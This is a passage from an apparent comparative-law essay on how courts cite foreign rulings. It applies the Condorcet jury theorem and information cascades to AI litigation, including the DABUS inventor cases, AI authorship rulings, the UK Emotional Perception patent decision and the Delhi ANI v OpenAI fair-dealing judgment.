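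Benvenisti uses the same reasoning to explain the US Supreme Court's absence, arguing that the US government sets many global standards and needs little protection from foreign pressure. That is plausible, but American judges also have an enormous domestic case law and less need to look elsewhere. The theory is hard to test because he allows that judges may behave as it predicts without consciously following its logic. It seems to best suit AI cases about surveillance or automated government decisions, in which a court restrains its own state. It seems to suit copyright cases less well, since both sides are usually private. Even so, a judge who feared that requiring licences would drive developers abroad would be relieved if foreign courts also required licences.

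Each of the three accounts implies a different pattern of citation. If judges mostly want to persuade, they will cite prestigious courts that agree with them. A judge acting on Waldron's theory would survey many countries and discuss the ones that disagree. If Benvenisti is right, judges will cite foreign rulings most often where foreign pressure on their government is strongest, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

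### Objections to citing foreign rulings

Some American judges and politicians think courts should not consult foreign rulings, at least on constitutional questions. They object that foreign judges are not accountable to American voters, and that with so much foreign law available, a judge can always find some that supports her. John Roberts, now chief justice, said that if France or Italy did not provide the desired answer, a judge could find it "in the decisions of Somalia or Japan or Indonesia, or wherever." Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Roper*, called it "sophistry" to invoke foreign law only when one agrees with it. Oklahoma amended its constitution in 2010 to forbid its courts to consider other nations' legal precepts, but federal courts blocked the amendment.

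The usual reply to the democratic objection is that persuasive authority leaves the decision with the domestic judge. Some constitutions settle the matter, as South Africa's does by expressly allowing judges to consider foreign law. *The Controversial Status of International and Comparative Law in the United States* (2010) lists US Supreme Court cases on slavery, compulsory vaccination and wheat markets in which justices consulted foreign law. It also reports Judge Frank Easterbrook's finding that the practice had been stable for a long time. This history undercuts the complaint that foreign citation is a recent invention, though it doesn't show that the practice is a good one.

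The democratic objection is weaker in most AI cases than it was in *Roper*. When a supreme court interprets a constitution, voters can seldom reverse it. Most of the disputed AI rulings interpret ordinary statutes, which a legislature can amend. But amending a copyright act can take years, partly because publishers and developers both lobby hard.

Benvenisti goes further and claims that foreign citation protects democracy, because it helps courts preserve some room for domestic decisions that outside pressure would otherwise remove. This reply depends on whether his account of what the courts are doing is correct.

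The charge that judges cite foreign rulings selectively is harder to answer. Waldron points out that Scalia also accused his colleagues of using American precedents opportunistically, yet did not conclude that courts should abandon precedent. But with domestic precedent, lawyers know which rulings a judge had to address, and an appeal court can correct her if she ignored one. Nobody can expect her to address the rulings of every court in the world.

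Clear criteria for citing foreign rulings would help, and Gelter and Siems mention proposals that judges cite only sufficiently similar countries, courts and cases. We could at least expect a judge who relied on *GEMA* to explain why she did not prefer *Getty*. Banning citation might make things worse, since judges could keep reading foreign rulings without admitting it. Gelter and Siems concluded from their European evidence that foreign citations at best give judges ideas, at worst are mostly ornamental, and do not damage sovereignty as critics fear. That is reassuring about Europe, but the courts they studied seldom cite foreign rulings.

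### What agreement among courts is worth

Suppose a judge surveys the foreign rulings fairly and finds that most of them reach the same result. In *The Law of Other States* (2006), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein asked how much weight she should give that majority. To answer this, they used a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

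The theorem is about a group choosing between two answers, one of which is right. If the members decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Take 11 courts, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is:

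P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.753

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k courts out of 11. The majority is therefore right about 75% of the time.

If ten of the courts copy the first, the chance falls back to 60%, because only one court has exercised any judgment. The chance is also 60% if only five courts copy the first, because those six form a majority whatever the other five decide. If two courts copy the first and the other eight decide independently, the chance is about 70%.

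Economists' work on information cascades shows how sensible judges can end up copying in this way. In a simple example, courts decide one after another, and each judge sees the earlier results but not the reasons for them. Each judge's own analysis is right 60% of the time. The first two judges reach the same answer. The third judge's analysis points the other way, but she has two equally reliable opinions against her one, so she follows them. The fourth judge realises that the third would have followed whatever her own analysis, so he learns nothing from her ruling. He is in the same position she was in, so he follows too, as does every later judge.

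If judges trust their own analysis whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the run of matching rulings that eventually forms will be right about 69% of the time. Adding a thousand more courts would not improve that figure. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) uses the jury theorem to examine this kind of sequential influence among courts. Real judges have some protection because they publish their reasons, so the third judge can read the first two judgments and may find that both made the same weak argument.

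Posner and Sunstein attach three conditions to their argument in *The Law of Other States*: the foreign decisions must reflect judgments based on the deciders' own information, the countries must be relevantly similar, and they must decide independently. *On Learning from Others* (2007), their reply to critics, repeats a warning about systematically biased courts. If each court has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 courts is right about 25% of the time, and adding courts lowers that figure further. This could happen with AI if judges in many countries shared a mistaken picture of how a model stores text.

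AI training rulings meet the first condition fairly well, since the London and Munich courts each heard their own evidence. They meet the similarity condition poorly, because the statutes and technology differed. *Getty* and *GEMA* therefore do not count as opposing votes on the same question, though commentators often set them against each other.

The rulings are only partly independent of one another. The first few came so close together that judges had little chance to copy, but later courts will have all of them to read. Repeat litigants can also cause correlated errors, and the theorem's calculation then no longer holds. If one company gives ten courts the same misleading account of its technology, all ten may make the same mistake without ever reading one another's judgments.

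The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Experts can test the factual question of whether a model can reproduce a given song. But courts have to predict whether AI output will damage the market for books, and whether the damage is unfair depends partly on values. A judge therefore has better reason to rely on foreign courts' findings about the technology than on how many courts ruled for each side, though even those findings may be out of date if they concern an older model.

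### How often judges cite foreign rulings

Scholars have shown great interest in courts' use of foreign law. Black and Epstein found that by February 2007 more than eighty law review articles had used Slaughter's term "transjudicial communication". In *The Law of Other States*, Posner and Sunstein wrote that consulting foreign law "seems to be the rule, not the exception," citing practice in countries such as Israel, Canada and Australia. But the largest counts from Europe show that courts there rarely cite foreign law openly.

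Siems and Gelter (2010) searched 636,172 decisions that the supreme courts of ten European countries issued between 2000 and 2007. They found 1,430 citations to a supreme court in another of the ten countries, about one for every 445 decisions. Irish citations of English rulings and Austrian citations of German ones made up more than half of the total.

These figures understate foreign influence. The search did not count an English judge's citation of an Australian case, or any borrowing a judge did not acknowledge. Many of the decisions were probably also routine, and foreign law would not have helped. When judges cited a foreign court, they usually did so by choice. An earlier version of the study, *Language, Legal Origins, and Culture before the Courts*, classified 1,077 of 1,426 citations as purely comparative.

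Siems and Gelter found that language skills, a shared legal family and cultural factors all helped explain which courts cited which. Courts were also more likely to cite those of populous countries. These influences are difficult to separate because two pairs of countries dominate the data. For example, Austria and Germany share a language and much of their legal tradition, and Germany is also far larger.

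For AI cases, the pattern suggests that *GEMA* will reach judges in Vienna more easily than judges in Ottawa, and that rulings in English will have an advantage almost everywhere. Machine translation has presumably lowered the language barrier since 2007, but it helps less when a judge does not know the legal system behind the translated judgment.

Newer research covers more countries. In *A Network Analysis of Judicial Cross-Citations in Europe*, Siems examined 2,967 citations between the highest private-law courts of 28 EU member states. In *Decoding Judicial Cross-Citations*, de Witte, Krisztián and colleagues (2024) coded 456 judgments to find out why judges cited foreign cases and how they engaged with them. But the team's data, described on *New project (since 2021)*, end in 2018, before the current wave of AI litigation.

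Practice outside Europe varies much more. Ng and Jacobson (2017) found that courts in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore cited foreign common-law cases in more than 60% of reported opinions. Zaring (2006) found that US federal courts rarely cited foreign rulings and that this had barely changed over time. The percentages from Asia and Europe are not directly comparable, because reported opinions tend to be more important. Still, the gap is so large that a foreign ruling on AI is probably much more likely to be cited openly in Singapore than in Paris or San Francisco.

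No one appears to have studied how often courts cite foreign rulings in AI cases. Judges in these cases may look abroad more than usual because they have few domestic rulings to rely on.

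## The same AI inventor claim tried in many countries

Stephen Thaler's patent applications are the closest thing to a controlled experiment in AI litigation. He built DABUS, a system of artificial neural networks, and credited it with two inventions: a food or drinks container and an emergency light beacon. From 2018 he applied for patents around the world, naming the machine as inventor and himself as its owner. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment, *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin called the British applications test cases. Thaler and his collaborators want to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the systems' owners can patent them.

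The applicant, the machine and the inventions were therefore the same in each country, but the law differed. Thaler also told each patent office that he was not the inventor, and the British office had no power to question this. Kitchin stressed that nobody in the British case had investigated whether DABUS really produced the inventions on its own. He added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

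These are the main decisions in order of date:

| Date | Place | Decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Dec 2019 | UK | Patent office | Refused |
| 27 Jan 2020 | European Patent Office | Receiving Section | Refused |
| 22 Apr 2020 | US | Patent office | Refused |
| 21 Sep 2020 | UK | High Court | Refused |
| 9 Feb 2021 | Australia | Patent office | Refused |
| 28 Jul 2021 | South Africa | Patent office | Granted |
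| 30 Jul 2021 | Australia | Federal Court, single judge | DABUS can be an inventor |
| 2 Sep 2021 | US | Federal trial court, Virginia | Refused |
| 21 Sep 2021 | UK | Court of Appeal | Refused, 2–1 |
| 11 Nov 2021 | Germany | Federal Patent Court | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted as inventor |
| 21 Dec 2021 | European Patent Office | Legal Board of Appeal | Refused |
| 13 Apr 2022 | Australia | Full Federal Court (appeal) | Refused, reversing the single judge |
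| 5 Aug 2022 | US | Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | Refused |
| 17 Mar 2023 | New Zealand | High Court | Refused |
| 30 Jun 2023 | South Korea | Seoul Administrative Court | Refused |
| 20 Dec 2023 | UK | Supreme Court | Refused |
| 16 May 2024 | Japan | Tokyo District Court | Refused |
| 11 Jun 2024 | Germany | Federal Court of Justice | Upheld the Federal Patent Court |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Japan | Intellectual Property High Court | Refused |
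| 26 Jun 2025 | Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court | DABUS refused, Thaler accepted as inventor |

South Africa is the only place in the table where Thaler obtained a patent with DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks only whether an application is formally complete, and it gave no reasons for the grant, so foreign judges had no argument to adopt. Thaler mentioned the South African patent to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, but the judges replied that the South African office had not been interpreting the American statute.

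### How judges treated the earlier rulings

In July 2021, Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for Thaler in the first Australian case, *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*. The British, European and American patent offices had already refused Thaler, as had the High Court in London. Beach reasoned that the word "inventor" can describe a thing as well as a person, that some inventions have no human inventor, and that nothing in the Australian Patents Act excludes machines. He also thought this reading suited the Act's stated purpose of promoting innovation.

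Beach found that the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which Thaler had filed, does not expressly require a human inventor. He otherwise set foreign law aside, so the earlier refusals did not start an information cascade in his court. Foreign statutes and decisions "cannot assist me", he wrote, because each result would depend on the wording and background of the local law. He did quote Oliver Wendell Holmes, from an American tax case of 1918, on how the meaning of words changes with time, but his argument is complete without the quotation.

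Five judges reversed his decision nine months later. By then the Court of Appeal in London had ruled, and both sides in Australia cited its judgment. The patent commissioner relied on the majority, while Thaler relied on Lord Justice Birss, who had agreed that a machine could not be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed because Thaler honestly believed DABUS was the inventor.

In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*, Allsop, Nicholas and colleagues (2022) noted that their result matched the English one and agreed with important parts of its reasoning. But they said they had to interpret the Australian wording, which differed materially. The British Act defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention", whereas the Australian Act has no definition. The judges worked instead from section 15, which lists who may receive a patent: the inventor, someone entitled to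 have the patent assigned to them, someone who derives title from either of these, or the legal representative of any of these people who has died.

Beach had read the list as four separate routes to a patent. In his view, Thaler could derive title from DABUS by owning the machine and possessing its output, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The appeal judges read the list as a chain of title that must begin with a human inventor. A machine has no legal identity, so it cannot assign anything.

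The Australian and English courts mostly reasoned in parallel. The Australian judges commented on the English ruling at the end of their judgment, after reaching their conclusion, and the result would stand without that comment. But Australian and English law are not fully independent. The Australian Act defines "invention" by reference to England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624, and Allsop and colleagues used nineteenth-century English cases to show that patents had always rewarded human ingenuity. Some of the agreement may therefore have a common source, as in Galton's objection to Tylor. The British judgment supports that explanation less, because Kitchin found no need to discuss the history in detail.

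Kitchin had many more foreign rulings available than Beach did, but he discussed none from another country's courts. He acknowledged that Thaler's project had achieved only limited success elsewhere, but said this did not help the British patent office, because the appeal depended on the Patents Act 1977. He found the European Patent Office's refusals "of some interest". Parliament had designed much of the 1977 Act to match the European Patent Convention, the treaty that office applies, but had left the sections on inventors out of its list of provisions meant to match.

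The American ruling is an even clearer case of parallel reasoning. Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* quotes the statute, which defines the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Federal Circuit applied a US Supreme Court precedent that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The court could have reached the same result if no other country had considered the question.

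The Tokyo District Court came closer to treating foreign results as evidence. It first concluded from the Japanese statute that an inventor must be human, then observed that many countries were cautious about reading AI into their existing definitions. It thought any change was a matter for the legislature. The foreign practice probably made the court more comfortable with its conclusion. The results alone do not show whether judges in New Zealand and South Korea borrowed from foreign rulings. Both countries' courts ruled after several others had refused Thaler, but they could also have reached the same answer from their own statutes.

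Kahn-Freund's test implied that the human-inventor rule would be easy to transplant. The rule now applies in many countries, but most of the courts seem to have found it in their own statutes instead of importing it. The DABUS cases therefore provide little evidence about how easily a rule can be transplanted. They are better evidence than a cascade would be that current patent statutes require a human inventor, but they do not show that this requirement is good policy. Both Kitchin and the Australian appeal judges left that question to others.

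### Germany's solution

Judges in Britain and Australia both started from Thaler's statement that he had not invented anything, but they differed in how comfortable they were with it. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts Kitchin, who thought the patent office was right to take the statement at face value, with the High Court of Australia, which refused to hear a further appeal in November 2022. Allsop and colleagues had already pointed out that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law. They left open whether the application had a human inventor after all, perhaps Thaler himself, because he owned, maintained and ran the system.

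In Germany, Thaler made several alternative requests, including one that named him as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The Federal Patent Court accepted this version in 2021, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. It held that only a human can be an inventor, but that an applicant can and must name a human even when an AI system helped to find the invention. The words about prompting DABUS were legally irrelevant, so they were no reason to refuse the application. The court rejected another version that named Thaler but also asked to state in the patent's description that an AI had created the invention.

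German and British law therefore both exclude machines as inventors, but they differ on what happens to an application when the applicant credits one. Thaler's British applications failed because he insisted that no human had invented anything, while his German application could proceed because the court accepted him as the inventor, whatever he believed about DABUS. The outcomes differed partly because he never argued in Britain that he was the inventor.

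The German court did not copy its solution from the British or Australian rulings, neither of which accepted a human inventor. The European Patent Office's appeal board similarly remarked in December 2021 that it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of such a machine from naming himself as inventor, but Germany's Federal Patent Court had ruled a month earlier. Borrowing is more likely in Switzerland, where lawyers routinely read German judgments and the Federal Administrative Court reached a similar solution a year after Germany's highest civil court. However, Thaler had also made a similar alternative request there, so the resemblance does not prove influence.

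American law has also moved towards treating AI as a tool, but it may require more from the human. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on American patent law, describes guidance from November 2025 in which the US patent office compared AI to laboratory equipment. The guidance does not bind courts, and judges have not yet endorsed it. Under American law, an inventor must conceive a definite idea of the complete, working invention, and stating the desired result is not enough. A person who only "prompted" an AI system might therefore be an inventor in Munich but not in the United States.

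### Who is the author of AI output

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His American application listed a machine as the author, and the US Copyright Office refused it. A federal trial court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in August 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit affirmed that decision in March 2025. The appeal judges reasoned that the Copyright Act assumes a human author throughout. For instance, copyright first belongs to the author, usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and can pass to the author's heirs.

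Thaler argued on appeal that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The judges refused to consider this because he had not properly raised it before the Copyright Office. The case therefore does not settle how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated picture. On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That refusal left the ruling in force but set no precedent of its own.

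Thaler lost again in India, but the registrar there accepted that the same picture could have a human author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* (August 2026) that the Indian Copyright Office refused to register DABUS as the author. However, under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The registrar held that Thaler was that person, since he had designed the system, chosen its training method and supplied its inputs. The registrar rejected the application after Thaler refused to change the named author.

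The registrar also held that AI-generated work could be original enough for copyright. He rejected Thaler's comparison of DABUS with companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as legal persons. India differed from the United States largely because it has a rule on computer-generated works, which has no American equivalent. The registrar's decision is administrative, so it has less weight than a court judgment.

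In the Chinese case *Li v Liu*, Li succeeded where Thaler had failed because Li claimed to be the author himself. He had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu removed Li's watermark and used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that the picture was an original work and that Li was its author. Li had chosen prompts describing the woman and the composition, set the model's parameters, and adjusted both until he was satisfied. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

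The Beijing judges agreed with the American ones that an AI model cannot be an author. The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office differ on whether prompting a model can make the user one. The office protected the human-written text and the author's arrangement in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book illustrated with an AI image generator, but not the individual pictures. As Mills explains, the office counts selection and modification but does not consider prompts alone enough. It thinks prompts give users too little control over what the generator draws. The Beijing court considered Li's repeated choices enough for authorship.

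Later Chinese courts have narrowed the gap by asking for better evidence of those choices. A court in Changshu protected an image of a heart-shaped balloon after its maker showed that he had revised his prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer could not show enough individual creative choices or reproduce the process, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The Beijing Internet Court itself later rejected a claim by someone who had kept no original record of how he generated his picture.

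These rulings share an approach, so it is plausible that *Li v Liu* influenced other courts in China. There is much less reason to suspect influence between China and the United States, because the American decisions are based on the Copyright Act and the Copyright Office's existing practice, while the Beijing court applied China's statutory requirements for a work. Whether a developer may train a model on other people's pictures is a separate question of copyright law.

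### A European test for British patents

Three of the judges who decided Thaler's British appeal, Lords Kitchin, Hamblen and Leggatt, also sat in a 2026 case in which the UK Supreme Court did adopt an approach from outside the country. The company Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that uses an artificial neural network to recommend music and other files. If a person liked one song, the system would recommend another that produces a similar emotional response. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application because patent law excludes computer programs "as such".

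Since 2006, British examiners had applied a four-step test from the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Aerotel*. They interpreted the patent claim, identified what the invention added to existing knowledge, asked whether this contribution consisted only of matter excluded from patents, and checked whether it was technical. A new program running on an ordinary computer could fail because the only new part was the program.

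A month after *Aerotel*, a European Patent Office appeal board rejected the test as inconsistent with the European Patent Convention. The board preferred the "any hardware" approach, under which a claim involving physical equipment, however ordinary, is not excluded as a mere program. The office's Enlarged Board of Appeal, its highest judicial body, firmly endorsed this approach in 2021. British courts nevertheless kept the *Aerotel* test for almost 20 years.

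The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) ended that disagreement on 11 February. The judges held unanimously that British courts should follow the Enlarged Board unless they are convinced that it is wrong or outside the range of reasonable disagreement. The Board's decisions do not strictly bind British courts, but the British exclusion for computer programs implements the convention, so the court and the Board were interpreting the same text. The judges also agreed with the criticism that *Aerotel* had confused whether something is an invention with whether it is new.

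Under the borrowed approach, an examiner first asks whether the claim describes an invention, and almost any hardware is enough. The examiner then removes features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character, in what the Enlarged Board called an intermediate step. Only the remaining features count when the examiner decides whether the invention is new and involves an inventive step, meaning that it would not have been obvious to a skilled person.

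Suppose a claim covers an ordinary server that uses a neural network to choose songs by mood. The claim passes the initial test because it includes a server. But if the examiner decides that choosing songs by mood has no technical character, the examiner disregards that feature, and the rest may be an obvious use of a computer. The new test therefore makes it easier for a claim to qualify as an invention without making it equally easy to get a patent.

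The court also had to decide whether a neural network is a computer program. Emotional Perception argued that "computer" meant only a conventional digital computer. The judges rejected this because it would tie the law to one kind of technology and leave out analogue and quantum computers. They held that a neural network is a program because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. The claim still passed because running the network required hardware.

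This is the clearest example of diffusion of the decisions discussed here. The judges named the approach they were adopting, explained why it deserved weight and overturned settled British law to accommodate it. Conditions also favoured borrowing, because Britain belongs to the convention and the European Patent Office grants patents that take effect there. The contrast with Thaler's appeal suggests that shared legal text mattered more than the topic of AI or the judges' general attitude to foreign law. Two cases cannot prove this, but the comparison is unusually close because three judges took part in both.

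The Supreme Court adopted only part of the European method. The European Patent Office judges inventive step by identifying a technical problem and asking whether the solution was obvious. The Supreme Court let British courts keep their own method, which comes from a case called *Pozzoli*. Dalton, Moir and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Perception AI*, suggest a way to fit the intermediate step into that British method. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, notes that British examiners may consult the European office's guidelines but do not have to follow them. Teubner would expect this kind of adjustment, in which a borrowed rule forces changes in the local law around it.

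The Supreme Court sent the application back to the UK Intellectual Property Office because nobody had yet argued about the intermediate step. GJE, another patent firm, reports that an examiner found on 28 May 2026 that the claims lacked an inventive step. World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* (2 October) reports that a hearing officer then refused the patent. The company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking", while the hearing officer said he had followed the Supreme Court.

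Lewis Silkin (2026) describes another application in which the examiner switched to the new test but still objected, after removing most of the claim's features as presentation of information. The European office also refuses software patents for lack of an inventive step, so these early results do not show that the borrowed rule has lost its European meaning. A better check would be to compare the two offices' decisions on the same invention, which is possible because companies often apply to both.

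## How an Indian court used Canadian, American and German law in ANI v OpenAI

Most of the DABUS judges kept to their own statutes. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court made much more use of foreign law when he ruled on a copyright claim against OpenAI on 24 July 2026. He usually explained how he was using it, which makes his judgment useful for studying closely how courts borrow foreign law. ANI, an Indian news agency, had sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. Bansal refused ANI's request for an interim injunction.

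The Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) runs to 135 pages and followed 21 days of hearings, which is a lot for an interim ruling. Six outside organisations took part, three on each side, and the court appointed two independent experts, known as amici curiae, to assist it. The findings are provisional, and Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* notes that Bansal said they have no bearing on the final outcome. However, SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) remarks that interim orders in Indian intellectual property cases often have far more influence than their formal status suggests.

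Bansal may have changed his mind about foreign law while writing the judgment. In *ANI v OpenAI*, Sudheendra (2026) reported, partly from another person's notes of the last hearing, that the judge did not intend to rely on foreign precedents. But Bansal begins the judgment by observing that courts in "uncharted areas" often take help from foreign rulings, and he warns that foreign statutes may be quite different.

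### What Section 52(1)(a) allows

India's Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it, and since 1994 this has included storing it electronically. Bansal held that even temporary storage counts. OpenAI admitted that it stored ANI's articles at least temporarily during training, so it needed a defence.

It relied on Section 52(1)(a), which permits fair dealing with a work for any of these purposes:

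- private or personal use, including research;
- criticism or review;
- reporting current events and current affairs.

A defendant must show both that its purpose is on the list and that its dealing was fair. OpenAI claimed the first purpose, whose wording Parliament has changed twice. The wording in the 1957 Act was "research or private study". Parliament replaced this in 1994 with "private use, including research" because it feared that a narrow reading of "private study" would lead to harassment of the public. In 2012 it added "or personal" after "private", and an explanation that the clause covers electronic storage.

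ANI objected that OpenAI's use was commercial, that the stored copies were themselves infringing, and that a company cannot make "private or personal use" of anything. Bansal rejected all three objections and found the dealing fair, so at first sight the training did not infringe ANI's copyright.

### What the judge did with each foreign ruling

Bansal cited 14 foreign rulings directly in his own reasoning on the copyright questions:

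| Ruling | Court | Use in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| *CCH v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004) | Supreme Court of Canada | Followed on users' rights and commercial research |
| *SOCAN v Bell Canada* (2012) | Supreme Court of Canada | Footnote supporting the point on commercial use |
| *Television New Zealand v Newsmonitor* (1994) | New Zealand | Same footnote |
| *Feist v Rural Telephone* (1991) | US Supreme Court | Support for the rule that nobody owns facts |
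| *Authors Guild v Google* (2015) | US appeals court | Support on commercial use and market harm |
| *Bartz v Anthropic* (2025) | US trial court | Support on lawful copies, purpose and market harm |
| *Kadrey v Meta* (2025) | US trial court | Support on memorisation and purpose |
| *Walter v Lane* (1900) | House of Lords | Not followed, because India had abandoned its test of originality |
| *Associated Press v Meltwater* (2013) | US trial court | Distinguished: 33 articles copied word for word, and no language model |
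| *Positive Black Talk v Cash Money* (2004) | US appeals court | Distinguished: about a song, which is more creative than news |
| *Infopaq* (2009) | EU Court of Justice | Distinguished: verbatim extracts |
| *Newspaper Licensing Agency v Meltwater* (2010) | English High Court | Distinguished: verbatim extracts and headlines |
| *Advance Local Media v Cohere* (2025) | US trial court | Distinguished: an early-stage ruling, with 50 allegedly verbatim copies |
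| *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) | Munich Regional Court | Distinguished on the training dates and the prompts |

The first seven rulings all helped OpenAI. ANI or its supporters had cited the other seven, and none of them changed the result. This pattern fits the objection of critics such as Justice Scalia that judges use foreign law selectively. But it may also reflect ANI's evidence, because several of the cases cited on ANI's side involved verbatim copying, and Bansal found no substantial copying of ANI's articles.

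Bansal got most of the rulings from the lawyers. OpenAI and one of the amici, Professor Arul George Scaria, both cited *CCH*, and lawyers on both sides cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Bansal's summary of the arguments does not mention *Authors Guild* or the New Zealand case. He may have found those two himself or taken them from written submissions that he did not summarise.

### Whether the Canadian reading of "research" fits

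In *CCH*, legal publishers sued a law society whose library photocopied cases and articles for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was fair dealing for research. In *From CCH to ChatGPT*, Geist calls the decision the foundation of the Indian analysis. Bansal took from the decision the idea that fair dealing is a right of users, which courts should not read restrictively. He also adopted its view that research can be commercial, since a lawyer who looks up cases for a paying client is still doing research.

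The evidence of influence is strongest for users' rights. An earlier Delhi ruling had already said that Section 52 needed a liberal construction, but after quoting *CCH*, Bansal described the section as defining users' rights and as "an integral part of the Copyright Act", the Canadian court's own phrase. He probably did not need *CCH* to decide that research could be commercial. He had already pointed out that several other exceptions in Section 52 expressly exclude commercial use while this one does not, and that paid reviewers and journalists can rely on the purposes listed alongside research. Geist's word "foundation" therefore fairly describes the role of *CCH* in the users' rights point but somewhat overstates its role in the decision on commercial research.

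Bansal called the Canadian provision *pari materia* with the Indian one, meaning that the two deal with the same subject and can be read together. That was truer before 1994, when India's Act still used the phrase the Canadian judges were interpreting, "research or private study". The Canadian statute treats research as a purpose of its own, while the current Indian one introduces it with the word "including", as an example of private or personal use. The passage Bansal quoted says that research is not limited to "non-commercial or private contexts". An Indian court can easily accept the part about commerce, but the part about private contexts is hard to reconcile with a clause that puts research under private use. The Indian Music Industry, which supported ANI, argued that "including" limited the clause in this way.

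Bansal based his answer on Indian law. He held that "private" can describe a company as well as a person, citing dictionaries and a 2009 Indian Supreme Court decision about a dance performed at an educational institution. He reasoned that OpenAI's use was private because nobody outside the company could read or download the training data. Adarsh Ramanujan, the other amicus, had argued that the Supreme Court never really considered whether institutions qualify. He also objected that the training happens in private but results in a product for the public. The second objection seems strong if the purpose of training a commercial model is to sell access to it.

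*CCH* also doesn't settle whether a machine can do research, since the readers in that case were lawyers. Bansal relied instead on "updating construction", the principle that courts should apply old statutes in light of new technology. The Indian Supreme Court, quoting an English textbook, had used it in 1996 to admit expert evidence on typewriting under an 1872 Act. Geist points out that no Canadian court has yet ruled on fair dealing and AI training, so the Canadian doctrine has supported a result in India that no Canadian court has reached.

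The transplant-effect study gives some reason to doubt that this reading of "research" will last, because Bansal did not explain how it fits the different Indian wording. But Canadian copyright law was already familiar in India. In *Eastern Book Company v D.B. Modak* (2008), the Indian Supreme Court adopted the *CCH* test of originality, which requires skill and judgment, not just hard work. That decision binds the Delhi High Court and prevented ANI from relying on *Walter v Lane*, which had given newspaper reporters copyright in their reports of speeches.

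### How much American fair use came in

The four fair use factors are the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. One Delhi bench remarked in 2012 that India used the same factors, but another held in 2016 that American rulings applying them had no persuasive value. Bansal declined to adopt the four-factor test. He recorded a "broad consensus" among the lawyers that it did not apply in India, although he also summarised OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had adapted it.

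He also passed over the six fairness factors in *CCH*, and wrote three questions for the case:

1. Did OpenAI use ANI's works only for training?
2. Would the use compete with ANI or harm its legitimate interests?
3. Does ChatGPT serve the public interest?

Bansal answered all three questions in OpenAI's favour. On the second, he noted that ANI had produced no evidence of lost market share or subscription revenue. He described his questions as broadly in line with Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Article 9 lets countries permit copying in "certain special cases" that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. His question about competition clearly resembles these conditions, but the one about public interest has no counterpart in the article.

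None of the three questions concerns how much OpenAI took. The omission is surprising because training on an article normally means copying all of it. The amount taken is a factor in the American test, in *CCH*, and in English and Indian tests that Bansal discussed. An appeal court could reasonably ask why he left it out.

Bansal returned to American law on the second question. He quoted *Bartz* to show that training was transformative, meaning that it served a different purpose from the original works, and that it did not displace them in the market. He concluded that OpenAI's use differed from ANI's in "purpose and character", a phrase from the first American factor. The first and fourth factors therefore influenced his decision on fairness even though he had rejected the test as a whole.

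Foreign law did not add a new purpose to India's closed list, because Bansal had already found that training was private use including research. But his reading of "private" makes the list much less restrictive. If a company's internal copying is private whatever it later sells, most developers of commercial models will pass the purpose test, and the outcome will depend almost entirely on whether the copying is fair. Indian law would then work more like American fair use, though mainly because of how Bansal interpreted the word "private" in Indian law.

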